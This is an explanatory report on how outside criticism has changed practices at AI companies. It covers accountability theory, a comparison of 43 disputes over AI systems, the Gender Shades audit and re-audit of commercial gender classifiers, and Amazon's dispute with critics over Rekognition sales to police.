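# How outside criticism has changed practices inside AI labs

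## What counts as outside criticism changing a lab's practice

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) make most decisions about their products themselves, including which data to train on, what to test before release, what to publish about the results and which customers to serve. Researchers, journalists, campaigners, users, unions, courts and regulators have all tried to influence those decisions from outside, and companies have often changed something afterwards. It is harder to establish whether the criticism caused the change, and the answer depends partly on what counts as criticism and as change.

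In this report, a lab is any company or research group that develops AI models, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Clearview AI, which has supplied face-matching software to police forces. Outside criticism is a public or private demand for change from people who do not run the lab, such as the March 2023 open letter calling on developers to pause training of the most powerful models for six months. Staff count as outside critics when they appeal to the public or join an outside campaign, as Google workers did when they demonstrated against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

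A practice change is an observable change to one of a lab's products, documents, contracts, tests or datasets. An announcement does not count until the lab carries it out. Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, said in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18, but its practice changed only when the chats closed. A channel is the route by which criticism reaches a lab and puts pressure on it to act, such as the copyright lawsuit that authors brought against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, over pirated books. That suit ended in a partial concession, a change that meets part of a demand and leaves the contested practice otherwise in place. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay at least $1.5 billion and destroy the datasets containing pirated copies, but the settlement did not stop it from training on books it had bought. *Push and Pushback in Contesting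 AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) describes these disputes in a comparison of 43 challenges to AI systems.

### Why a company would answer its critics at all

A lab has no general duty to reply to a petition. Discussions of when an organisation does have to answer usually start with a definition from public administration. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), which is about the institutions of the European Union, describes accountability as a relationship between an actor, who has to explain and justify its conduct, and a forum, the person or body that receives the explanation. The forum must be able to ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor must face possible consequences.

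Those consequences can be a fine, a court order or bad publicity, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose mismanagement and leave it to parliament to act. For Bovens, a sanction must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. Transparency also fails the test, because publishing a document does not put it before anyone in particular who can question it.

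Bovens distinguishes political, legal, administrative, professional and social forums. Most critics of AI labs belong to the social kind, which includes interest groups, charities and customers. He is doubtful about this kind because organisations usually answer such groups voluntarily, and the groups often lack any means of judging or sanctioning them. The channel a complaint goes through therefore deserves as much attention as the complaint itself. A campaigner who cannot sanction a lab has to find someone who can, such as a judge, a large customer or a regulator.

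### Five questions to put to any case

1. What exactly did the critics demand? A company can claim to have met a vague demand with almost anything.
2. What observably changed? The evidence should be a product, contract, dataset or document that an outsider could check.
3. Does the timing, or the lab's own account, link the change to the demand?
4. Did labs that nobody had criticised change as well?
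5. Did the change last?

The first two questions together also identify outcomes that are neither victory nor defeat. *Was It Worth the Effort?* (Giugni, 1998), a review of research on what protest movements achieve, describes a scheme by the sociologist William Gamson that separates whether a target accepted its challengers as legitimate from whether it gave them anything. In Gamson's terms, a lab has pre-empted its critics if it fixes its product but refuses to deal with them, and co-opted them if it seats them on an advisory panel but changes nothing.

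The fourth question calls for something like a control group, which few cases offer. The 2018 Gender Shades audit of facial analysis software is an exception, since a follow-up compared the companies it had named with others it had not. Bovens points out that organisations anticipate negative judgements and learn from seeing others held to account, so an unnamed lab may improve its product for fear of being named next. If both groups improve, the comparison can't show whether the criticism influenced all of them or had no effect.

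Whether a change lasted depends on what critics wanted. Scatter Lab, a South Korean company, withdrew its chatbot Lee Luda in January 2021 after complaints about hate speech and its use of private messages from a dating app. It released a new version in 2022, along with an ethics checklist. Critics who wanted the chatbot gone got that for about a year, but if the new version was better, it could count as a success for those who wanted the chatbot improved.

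### Rival explanations

Even a change that comes quickly and matches the demand may have another cause. Giugni gives the example of the Brent Spar, a disused oil installation in the North Sea that Shell planned to dispose of in 1995. Greenpeace called a boycott, drivers avoided Shell's petrol stations, and the company dropped the plan within weeks. Although the boycott seems to be the clear cause, Giugni notes that one cannot rule out in advance that someone else, such as a politician, persuaded Shell. The sociologist Charles Tilly, whom Giugni cites, drew the problem as three overlapping circles: what a movement asks for, what its actions bring about, and what outside events bring about. Outside events can satisfy a movement's demands on their own or in combination with its actions.

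For AI labs, four rivals come up most.

The lab may already have planned the change. A roadmap, budget or contract that predates the criticism would support this, though the criticism may still have led the lab to make the change sooner.

A lab may have changed a practice because a competitor did so first. To test this, a researcher can check the order in which companies adopted the change and whether it made the product easier to sell. If firms that faced no criticism adopted it at the same time as their criticized rivals, competition is the better explanation.

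A new law may have forced the change. If so, the lab would probably act near the date the law takes effect, only in the places it covers, and no further than it requires. But critics sometimes get the law passed. Pi and colleagues credit campaigning by deepfake victims and their supporters for the US Take It Down Act of May 2025. A lab that changes its image tools to comply with the act is also responding indirectly to that campaign.

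The last rival explanation for a change in practice is an accident. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian 20 feet in California. The state suspended Cruise's permit, and the company recalled the fleet to update its software. Before crediting earlier critics of driverless cars with the recall, one would want evidence that it addressed their wider complaints and not only the fault behind this crash.

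Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, grades such evidence by whether an explanation must pass a given test to survive and whether passing is enough to confirm it. An explanation must pass a "hoop" test to survive, but passing does not confirm it. For example, criticism can only have caused a lab's decision if it came before the decision. Passing a "smoking-gun" test confirms an explanation, but failing does not rule it out. Minutes showing that executives dropped a feature because of a newspaper story would confirm that criticism caused the change, but few companies publish their minutes, so their absence is only weak evidence against it. A short gap between complaint and change is a "straw in the wind", which makes it only slightly more likely that the complaint caused the change. "Doubly decisive" evidence confirms one explanation and eliminates the others, though Collier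 warns that social scientists can seldom eliminate an explanation for good.

A lab's own statement about why it changed a practice is hard to weigh as evidence. The lab may credit its critics to look responsive, or deny their influence to avoid encouraging more criticism. The statement is stronger evidence when it goes against the lab's interest or when internal documents support it.

The explanations also do not always compete. *Teaching Process Tracing* (2011), a set of exercises that accompanies Collier's article, distinguishes rival explanations that exclude each other from those that can both be true. When both can be true, proving one does not test the other. For example, a lab can have both a commercial reason and a public-relations reason to withdraw a product. Johnson, Moharana and colleagues faced this problem in *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of 40 campaigns to have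 an algorithm abandoned, 24 of which succeeded. They worked from public documents, and they suspect that shareholder pressure and financial projections also influenced some of the organisations that abandoned an algorithm.

### What 43 disputes have in common

Pi and colleagues' comparison is broader because it follows both sides of each dispute and includes demands for less than abandonment. They treat critics as a forum in Bovens's sense, though one that has to assert its standing. Companies and agencies are the actors, who accept, resist or evade the duty to explain.

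The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, for words such as "protest", "lawsuit" and "petition", and got 296 results. They added news reports, the 40 campaigns from Johnson and colleagues, and 48 incidents from *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025). Removing duplicates left 87 candidates. To qualify, a case needed identifiable challengers making a concrete demand of an identifiable target. The team stopped adding cases once new ones produced no new categories. One researcher coded all 43 selected cases, and two others each checked half against that first coding. They disagreed over 12 cases, mostly because the first coder had missed a source, and settled these by discussion.

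Academic critiques did not qualify, and Gender Shades is not among the 43. Excluding them is a loss for the study of labs, because a published audit can itself pressure a lab to change.

The challengers fall into four kinds: affected individuals, public-interest groups, collectives of workers or professionals, and regulators. Pi and colleagues include regulators because a regulator facing a foreign company or an opaque system can have nearly as little leverage as a campaigner. The targets responded in six ways.

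| Response | Example | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity | A tribunal ordered the airline to compensate the customer |
| Denying or playing down harm | An official of a US eating-disorders charity accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot | The charity shut the chatbot down |
| Restricting who can complain, and where | Clearview AI argued that an Illinois privacy law did not bind a New York company | A court rejected the argument |
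| Justifying the system | Boris Johnson, then UK prime minister, called an exam-grading algorithm "robust" | The government restored teachers' grades |
| Avoiding scrutiny | Idaho claimed its formula for disability care budgets as a trade secret | Plaintiffs won a settlement on other legal grounds |
| Conceding little, or late | Amazon appealed a €32 million French fine for monitoring warehouse staff | The monitoring continued during the appeal |

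Most of these defences eventually failed, but they caused delays and put the burden of proving harm on the people who had complained.

Pi and colleagues sort outcomes into four levels. Individuals may get money or a corrected decision; the organisation may repair or withdraw the system; policies or services may change more widely; or little happens, or the dispute remains open. One case can reach several levels, in any order. For example, Character.AI restricted minors' chats before any of the families suing it had won a remedy. In the published coding, 16 of the 43 cases involved the withdrawal of a system or feature, and six produced a symbolic result or none. These figures are not success rates, because the team chose cases for variety rather than as a sample. Thirteen cases are coded as resolved within a year, but three of those, including the pause letter, ended within the year because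 nothing came of them.

Five factors, in the authors' reading, explain why outcomes differ:

- whether critics can trace a tangible harm to an identifiable decision
- whether they form a coalition and attract attention
- what compliance would cost the target, and whether it has an alternative to hand
- whether anyone can enforce a ruling
- how critics frame the problem, for instance as a single error or as part of a pattern

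Two of the disputes show the effect of enforcement. Anthropic and Clearview AI both faced well-documented complaints and organised opponents. Anthropic was subject to a US court's jurisdiction and settled. Clearview, a US company with no European office, has largely avoided paying the €95.7 million in fines that France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands imposed between 2022 and 2024. In Idaho, both enforcement and the way plaintiffs framed their case mattered. The trade-secret claim led them to argue instead that the state had denied them a fair chance to contest cuts to their care. They secured a settlement in 2017, and in 2025 a court held the state in contempt for not carrying it out.

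Pi and colleagues go further and argue that strength in one factor cannot make up for weakness in another, so a strong coalition cannot replace enforceable law. Their own cases give some reason to doubt this. Google declined to renew Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, after staff protested, though no court or regulator compelled it to.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to labs. Going by the case descriptions, 16 of the 43 disputes concerned public bodies such as welfare departments and police forces, and about as many concerned companies that develop AI. Most of the rest involved organisations that only use it. The type of organisation probably matters most to how hard it is to give way. Pi and colleagues cite four disputes that ended quickly because the harm was obvious and an alternative was easy to adopt: the UK exam grades, a hospital's vaccine rota,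 the eating-disorders chatbot and Scatter Lab's chatbot Lee Luda. In the first three, the organisation could fall back on human judgement. Only Scatter Lab had to withdraw its own product, and it later brought that product back.

The evidence also comes from disputes that reached the press, a court or a regulator, so it misses faults that a lab fixed quietly after a private email and complaints that everyone ignored. Richards and colleagues found that only 48 of the 962 incidents in the database had a tagged public response from those responsible, which gives some idea of how common silence is, although editors began tagging responses only in 2023. They also found that an identifiable culprit did not make accountability more likely. Incidents in which a large technology company had both built and run the system drew few formal responses or none, while deepfakes by unknown makers prompted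 the strongest calls for legislation. This seems to conflict with the first of the five factors, but the two studies measure different things. A public acknowledgement is not a practice change, and every case in the later study had an identifiable target by design.

A more basic problem is that Pi and colleagues derived the five factors from the same 43 cases that the factors are meant to explain. Someone who already knows that a campaign failed can easily conclude that its target had too much to lose. Pi and colleagues did not test the factors by scoring a second set of disputes before looking at how they ended.

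## The Gender Shades audit and the companies it named

Gender Shades was an outside audit of software that labels the person in a photograph as male or female. Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Timnit Gebru, who had joined Microsoft Research by the time the results came out, tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells its software as Face++. They published the results in February 2018. That August, Buolamwini and another researcher, Deborah Raji, retested the three companies' products and added one each from Amazon and the smaller firm Kairos.

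### How the audit worked

In *Gender Shades*, the MIT Media Lab's Q&A about the project, Buolamwini recalls running her photograph through four demos of facial analysis software. Two detected no face, and the other two classified her as male. To find out whether these errors were specific to her face, she needed a test set that included many darker-skinned women.

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) found few darker-skinned women in two existing face datasets. They made up 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, a US government benchmark, and 7.4% of those in Adience, a benchmark for gender classifiers. Software could mislabel every one of these women and still score above 92% on either dataset.

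The replacement, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, consists of official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. Buolamwini and Gebru chose countries where women hold many seats and where either most people have dark skin or most have light skin. Women make up 44.6% of the set and darker-skinned people 46.4%. The sitters mostly face the camera in even light, so error rates on everyday snapshots would probably be higher.

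The researchers classified skin by the Fitzpatrick scale, six types that dermatologists use to judge the risk of sunburn and skin cancer. Three people, including both authors, labelled the portraits, and a dermatologist decided the final type. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker, so an error of one type would usually not change a person's group. Buolamwini and Gebru preferred skin type to race because racial categories differ between countries and each covers a wide range of skin colours. They assigned gender from names, titles and appearance, with two categories because the products returned only two. They acknowledge that this is a crude view of gender and does not address transgender identities.

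In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through each company's API, the interface that outside programs use to send inputs to a model and receive its outputs. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) calls this a "carrier puppet" design. The auditor poses as a developer who is building an app on the model and could pass its errors on to the app's users. This gave the auditors direct access to the model. Because they used the service as advertised, they also ran less risk of breaching its terms or the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US anti-hacking law.

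For any subgroup S, the error rate is:

err(S) = 100 × (wrong labels returned for faces in S) ÷ (all labels returned for faces in S)

IBM's product, for example, mislabelled about 94 of the 271 darker-skinned women, or 34.7%. The calculation excludes photographs in which the software finds no face, so failing to detect Buolamwini's face, as two demonstrations did, would not have raised their error rates. The original paper calls the measure "1−PPV", or one minus the positive predictive value. 1−PPV normally means the share of "female" labels that are wrong, but the published figures fit the formula above.

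| Subgroup | People | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 271 | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 318 | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 296 | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 385 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 1,270 | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

A customer who saw only the overall figures in the bottom row might have thought all three products fit for use. Other tests at the time also reported overall accuracy. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Four Popular Face Recognition Tools*, Jung, An and colleagues (2018) tested software from the same three companies and Amazon on several other datasets and found that all but IBM's identified gender with more than 90% accuracy. The subgroup rows show that the errors were concentrated among darker-skinned women, who were 21.3% of the benchmark but accounted for between 61% and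 72% of each product's mistakes. For women with the darkest skin, type VI, two of the products were wrong 46.5% and 46.8% of the time, about as often as random guessing would be, according to MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*.

Differences in image quality could have produced the same pattern, because the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore analysed the South African portraits separately, since these had comparable resolution and showed the widest range of skin types. Error rates for darker-skinned women in this group were 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM, close to those for the whole set. They conclude that image quality does not fully explain the gap. They also warn that skin colour alone may not be the cause, since it may go along with face shapes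 or styles of dress and grooming that were scarce in the companies' training data.

### Private notice, then names in public

Security researchers who find a flaw in a product often tell the maker first, allow some time for a fix, and then publish. Raji and Buolamwini describe how Gender Shades followed a similar procedure, which they propose for general use and call "coordinated bias disclosure". The auditors sent the paper, without company names, to the three companies on 19 December 2017 (22 December in Buolamwini's account for the MIT Media Lab). The names became public on 9 February 2018, when the *New York Times* published Lohr's *Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy*, which reported the findings and linked to the full paper. Buolamwini presented the study on 24 February to a conference of academics, companies and policymakers. She also publicised IBM's own results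 for its new version, because the procedure calls for publishing a company's response even if the company has already fixed the fault.

The companies had 52 days' warning before the press coverage. In that time, IBM wrote a long reply in which it accepted that its service was less accurate for some groups and promised a new version within weeks. Microsoft said in a short statement that it had already taken steps to improve accuracy and was investing in more research on bias. Face++ had not answered by 6 February.

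### The second test

Raji and Buolamwini ran the benchmark again on 21 August 2018. All three companies had released new versions by then, IBM 66 days after the private notice of 19 December 2017, Microsoft after 189 days and Face++ after 190. Microsoft announced its update on 26 June 2018, which matches a count from that notice. The same count puts IBM's release on 23 February, the day before the conference presentation. Counted from the first press coverage, the delays were 14, 137 and 138 days.

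The error gap is the difference between a product's error rates for its worst and best subgroups.

| Company | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 points | 16.71 points | 51% |
| Microsoft | 20.8 points | 1.52 points | 93% |
| Face++ | 33.7 points | 3.6 points | 89% |

The last column is the fall divided by the starting gap. For IBM that is (34.4 − 16.71) ÷ 34.4, or about 51%.

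Nearly all of the improvement was in results for darker-skinned women. IBM's error rate for them fell from 34.7% to 16.97%, Microsoft's from 20.8% to 1.52%, and Face++'s from 34.5% to about 4%. Accuracy for lighter-skinned men barely improved because the products already made hardly any mistakes on them. No company had to sacrifice accuracy for one group to improve it for another, and overall error fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. The first study had raised the concern that cameras capture dark skin poorly, but the new versions did much better on the same photographs.

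Microsoft's 1.52% error rate for darker-skinned women represents about four misclassified women, and each additional error would raise the rate by almost 0.4 points. The sample is too small to rank Microsoft firmly above Face++, but chance cannot explain IBM's drop from roughly 94 errors to 46, or the larger drops at the other two companies. All three products still had their highest error rates for darker-skinned women.

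### How much of this the audit caused

IBM acted first, but the audit had less influence on its new model than on the other companies' changes. IBM told Buolamwini in its reply that the work had already been going on for nine months. Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson system, told MIT News much the same and added that the model "isn't specifically a response to her paper". Counting back from February 2018, the work would have started in about May 2017, when Buolamwini and Gebru were still running their tests and some seven months before they told IBM about them. IBM had reasons to play down a critic's influence, but Puri described a different neural network and half a million new training images, which would be a lot to put together in the nine weeks after IBM was notified.

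The audit may have influenced IBM in smaller ways. The release came a day before the presentation, so someone at IBM probably took the date into account. Puri also said that IBM tested the new model on Buolamwini's benchmark because of the questions she had raised, which was a modest change in testing practice.

The connection is stronger for Microsoft. In its June announcement, Microsoft described the update as a response to recent concerns that commercial products did worst on darker-skinned women, and it linked to the Gender Shades project. The team had expanded its training and test data, begun collecting new data focused on skin tone, gender and age, and made the classifier more precise. These changes closely matched the audit's criticisms. Microsoft claimed that errors for darker-skinned people had fallen by a factor of up to 20, and the re-audit's figures for darker-skinned women imply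 a factor of about 14.

Microsoft, unlike the other companies, also had a link to the paper, which lists Gebru's address as Microsoft Research in New York. Hanna Wallach, one of the fairness experts who advised the product team, worked in Microsoft's New York lab. The announcement does not mention Gebru, and Microsoft's February statement that it had already taken steps does not show how early the work began. Some of the pressure may have come from colleagues, so the changes may not have been purely a response to outside criticism.

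Timing is the only evidence that the audit prompted Face++ to update its product. Raji and Buolamwini found no public response from the company, though they looked only at English-language sources. Face++ released its new version one day after Microsoft's, too soon to have been reacting to Microsoft's release.

Amazon and Kairos were the comparison group. In August 2018 neither made any mistakes on lighter-skinned men, but Amazon mislabelled 31.37% of darker-skinned women and Kairos 22.5%. Those rates are similar to those of the named companies in May 2017. This is the result one would expect if naming a company spurs it to act but does not affect its competitors.

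To estimate the effect of naming companies, researchers would subtract the improvement at the unnamed companies from the improvement at the named ones over the same period. Nobody ran the benchmark on Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their improvement is unknown. If Kairos had a gap of 40 points in May 2017, it closed 17.5 points without being named, about as many as IBM, but if its gap was already 22.5 points, it closed none. Raji and Buolamwini accept that they can draw no conclusion about how fast the unnamed products improved.

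Microsoft and Face++ must have closed a larger share of their gaps than the two unnamed companies, Amazon and Kairos, whatever gaps those two started with. Microsoft's gap in 2018 was about 7% of its gap in 2017. For Amazon to have improved as much, its gap of 31.37 points would have to have started at over 400 points, and a gap cannot exceed 100. The same calculation gives an impossible starting gap for Kairos, and for both companies at Face++'s rate of improvement. IBM may not have outpaced both unnamed companies, because it closed 51% of its gap, and Kairos would have matched that if it had started with a gap of about 46 points.

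The comparison shows which companies improved faster, but not why. Kairos and Amazon, which Gender Shades did not name, make poor controls. The researchers picked Kairos partly because it had engaged publicly with Gender Shades, including through an article by its chief executive, so it was already responding to the audit. They picked Amazon because it was promoting face recognition to the police, and the American Civil Liberties Union had published its own test of Amazon's software.

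Amazon was also updating its product regularly. Amazon Web Services (2018) announced better gender results on 21 November 2018, two months before Raji and Buolamwini published their findings about it on 24 January 2019. Amazon improved gender identification again on 18 March, while it was publicly disputing the re-audit. Amazon Web Services' *Amazon Rekognition Launches Enhanced Face Analysis* (2019) describes this as the fifth model update since the service began. The March update came less than eight weeks after the re-audit named Amazon, but updates were so frequent that one was likely to follow soon after any criticism. The same caution applies to some degree to the three companies in the first study.

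Interest in bias was also growing across the industry. A VentureBeat report on an IBM dataset lists AI bias-detection tools from Accenture and Google as well as Microsoft and IBM. Gender Shades had not tested products from Accenture or Google, though it may have contributed to that wider interest.

Raji and Buolamwini attribute much of the result to naming several competitors at once. Some earlier audits had kept the companies anonymous, so the public had no company to press. Others had named a single company, which put no direct pressure on its rivals. When customers can compare three competing products, a company that fixes its own makes the others look worse. Those companies then have to follow or risk losing business and attracting more scrutiny. Naming several well-known companies also makes for a better news story.

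This is plausible, but the study cannot separate the effect of naming companies together from the effect of naming them at all, because nobody audited a comparable company alone in the same way. The order of events does not help much either. IBM's release could have put pressure on the other two, but they took another four months.

### How much the companies fixed

IBM tested the new version of its system on a replica of the Gender Shades test and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM's figure would mean the error rate had fallen to a tenth of its 2017 level, rather than to half.

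The difference arises mainly because IBM and the auditors counted different answers. IBM's software returns a confidence score with each label. IBM included only answers with a confidence above 99%, while the auditors took whichever label had the higher score. If the software labeled a woman "male" with 80% confidence, the auditors would record a mistake and IBM would leave her out.

Either method can suit a particular customer. A customer who discards every low-confidence answer will see an error rate closer to IBM's, but also needs to know how many people get no usable answer, and who they are. In the 2017 test, IBM's confidence scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people and ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women. If the new version behaved similarly, the threshold removed more portraits of darker-skinned women, the group whose error rate was in dispute.

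The companies may also have fitted their products to the test. Raji and Buolamwini had not given them the benchmark, but the 2018 paper contained enough information for anyone to rebuild it from parliamentary websites, and IBM had evidently tested on a version of it. A model tuned to politicians' portraits could score well on them and still fail on other photographs. Running the new versions on a second balanced set would check for this, and Raji and Buolamwini list it as future work.

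Better gender labels did not necessarily mean better face recognition, the technology that worried most critics. A gender classifier sorts one photograph into a category, whereas face recognition compares two photographs and decides whether they show the same person. In December 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, published *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), a test of 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people.

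The largest differences were in false positives, where the software identifies two different people as the same person. False positive rates often varied between demographic groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. In good-quality photographs from immigration applications, they were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans. False negatives, where the software fails to match two pictures of the same person, usually varied by a factor of less than 3. White and African American faces had the lowest false negative rates in police mugshots, which were taken with equipment set up for all skin colours, but in poorer-quality border-crossing pictures the rates were generally highest for people born in Africa and the Caribbean.

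False positives can do serious damage when police search for a suspect. *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, a retrospective by the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, honours Robert Williams. Police wrongfully arrested him in front of his family after a face recognition system misidentified him.

The NIST report gave some support to both critics and defenders of face recognition. NIST confirmed that error rates differ by race and sex across much of the industry. It also pointed out that two much-cited studies of gender classification had not tested face recognition, though people had used them to condemn it. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Federal study finds race, gender affect face-scanning tech*, NIST credited two MIT studies led by Buolamwini with providing a "cautionary tale" while suggesting that they had confused the public. The Los Angeles Times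 (2019) expected neither critics nor defenders to change their positions much because of the report.

The NIST results also cannot show whether the 2018 repairs carried over from one task to the other, because developers submitted prototypes, which were not necessarily the products they sold. Microsoft took part, but Amazon did not. A NIST official explained that Amazon's cloud-based software did not work with the agency's procedures. The results do suggest that unrepresentative training data, the cause Microsoft and IBM had given, was a reasonable explanation. Several algorithms from Chinese developers had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, while most other algorithms had high ones.

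Collecting more varied data raised a problem of consent. IBM followed its new model with Diversity in Faces, a dataset of about a million annotated face images intended to help developers find and reduce bias. It took the pictures from a large set of photographs that people had uploaded to Flickr under Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse. Those licences deal with copyright, but the uploaders could hardly have foreseen that a company would use the pictures for face recognition research, and the people pictured were often not the ones who had uploaded them. In a 2023 revision of their paper, Raji and Buolamwini describe the dataset as an attempt to fix what Gender Shades had exposed, and object that the users could not possibly have consented to it. A company that wants equal accuracy for a group needs more faces from that group, so the audit's main remedy puts more people's faces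 into such collections.

The Algorithmic Justice League no longer distributes the Gender Shades benchmark, because European data protection law now covers many of the parliamentarians' portraits. It has instead released the original answers from the three audited products. Researchers can use those to check the 2017 results, but they would have to assemble the portraits again to test a newer model.

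How much the companies conceded depends on which of Buolamwini's demands they are judged against. In the paper, she and Gebru asked companies to report accuracy by subgroup and work to close the gaps, and all three companies made real progress on closing them. In her answers for the MIT Media Lab, Buolamwini also wanted police to stop using facial analysis systems that had not undergone a public audit of subgroup accuracy, and citizens to have a say in whether their towns used the technology at all. She wrote that even flawless software could be abused. An article in MIT Technology Review likewise argued that making face recognition less biased does not make it less dangerous. Judged against these broader demands, the 2018 updates were a partial concession, because they improved the product without changing how it was sold or used.

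The improved gender classifiers did not last long. In 2020, IBM announced that it would stop making facial recognition and analysis software, and Microsoft and Amazon halted sales of face recognition to the police. Microsoft announced that it would retire gender classification in 2023, along with the features for estimating emotion and age. Although the audit had shown that Microsoft could make its gender classifier far more accurate, the company decided that it should not offer a general-purpose one.

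Researchers have since become more doubtful about audits this narrow. In their revised paper, Raji and Buolamwini still argue that a tight focus helps to get the worst faults fixed, but they concede that companies may then improve only for the groups, task and products tested. Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues (2023), including both of them, surveyed the wider field, catalogued 438 individuals and 189 organisations that audit algorithms, and found no widely used standards for the work. Without standards, an outsider has trouble checking a company's claim that its product has passed an audit, and the researchers warn that such claims could make bias and harm worse. IBM's 3.46% is a small example of the problem, since the company ran its own version of an outside test, chose its own threshold and published a figure about a fifth of the auditors'.

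## Amazon's resistance and the halt in facial recognition sales to police

Critics had not yet published any test of how well Amazon's face recognition matched faces when they began asking the company to stop selling it to police. The product, Rekognition, is a cloud service that describes and matches faces. In May 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil rights group, reported that Amazon was marketing it aggressively to police. A timeline in ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test* covers the weeks that followed. On 18 June campaigners took a petition with over 150,000 signatures and a letter from nearly 70 organisations to Amazon's headquarters. The same day, 19 investor groups backed the demand and warned that the product could hurt the share price. Three days later Amazon staff wrote to Jeff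 Bezos, then chief executive, that they refused to "contribute to tools that violate human rights".

Amazon kept selling the software despite the staff's objection, which greater accuracy would not have addressed. Over the following year, the company argued with its critics mostly about accuracy.

### Members of Congress and 25,000 arrest photos

The ACLU published its own test on 26 July 2018. As Snow explained in *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (2018), ACLU staff built a database of 25,000 public arrest photographs and searched it for the face of every sitting member of the House and Senate. The test used Rekognition's default settings and cost $12.33. The software matched 28 of the 535 members to somebody else's arrest photo.

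That is about one member in 19. Each search compared one politician with 25,000 strangers, so the test involved more than 13 million comparisons, and about one in 480,000 produced a false match. A police force that searches a large database will therefore get false matches regularly, even if the software rarely errs on any single comparison.

Nearly 40% of the falsely matched members were people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress. With only 28 matches, chance alone would produce a skew that large about 1.5% of the time. The pattern is probably real, but it could partly reflect the mix of faces in the arrest photographs. The ACLU announced that two of the misidentified members, Jimmy Gomez and John Lewis, had written to Bezos that day to demand a meeting.

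Amazon objected to the test's confidence threshold. Rekognition scores each possible match and discards those below a threshold that the customer can set. The default was 80%, which an Amazon spokesperson called acceptable for photos of hot dogs and chairs but not for identifying people. Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) quotes the spokesperson saying that Amazon guided police to use at least 95%. A day after the test appeared, Matt Wood, who ran AI at Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services, put the figure at 99%. Amazon also repeated the test on a larger dataset and reported no misidentifications.

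A stricter threshold removes false matches but also misses some true ones, so the ACLU's figure would not apply to a police force that followed Amazon's advice. But that advice had not been consistent. In June 2017 Amazon had published a guide with the sheriff's office of Washington County, Oregon, on finding people in arrest photos, and its example used an 85% threshold.

The sheriff's office did not follow the advice either. In early 2019 it told the technology site Gizmodo that it neither set nor used a threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. According to *About-Face*, by the US watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), Amazon had helped design the office's system, which returned the five closest faces however low they scored. The ACLU's 80% threshold was therefore stricter than the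 practice of a police customer that Amazon had promoted. Officers in Washington County did, however, treat the results only as leads and made the final decisions themselves.

Amazon defended the arrangement, saying that humans reviewed every lead. Gizmodo reported that the company declined to say whether it tracked the thresholds its clients used, and that it said ignoring the 99% recommendation was not irresponsible use. Amazon later published guidelines telling police to always use a 99% threshold when identifying people. Its written advice had become firmer since 2017, but it had not committed to checking whether anyone followed it.

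### The rebuttal of January 2019

The day after the re-audit reported that Rekognition mislabelled 31% of darker-skinned women, Wood published AWS's reply, *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He called the research misleading and objected to its choice of task, settings and Rekognition version.

Wood was partly right about the task. Raji and Buolamwini had measured how often Rekognition got a person's gender wrong, whereas police would use its separate face-matching feature. *Note to Press* (2019), from the US technology think tank ITIF, made the same complaint about newspaper coverage, and NIST later drew the same distinction. But Wood also claimed that the two features differed completely in their underlying technology and training data. In an open letter that spring, AI researchers replied that many in the field see the two as closely related,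 and that developers can train facial analysis models on face recognition datasets. They considered bias in one a reason to worry about the other. Buolamwini pointed out that police can use gender labels to narrow a search, in which case a wrong label matters directly.

Wood's objection to the settings was weaker. He complained that the auditors had not disclosed a confidence threshold, and wrote that results were much better at the recommended level. A threshold can change the results, as IBM's self-test had shown. But Amazon's 99% recommendation was for police matching faces, and Wood gave no threshold for the gender test he offered as counter-evidence. Buolamwini replied that the software can give a wrong answer a high confidence score. She also cited NIST research showing that users often keep the default settings.

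Wood was correct that the auditors had tested an old version, since they ran their test in August 2018 and Amazon updated the service in November. Their results apply only to the version customers were getting that August, and Buolamwini asked how many had since switched to the new one.

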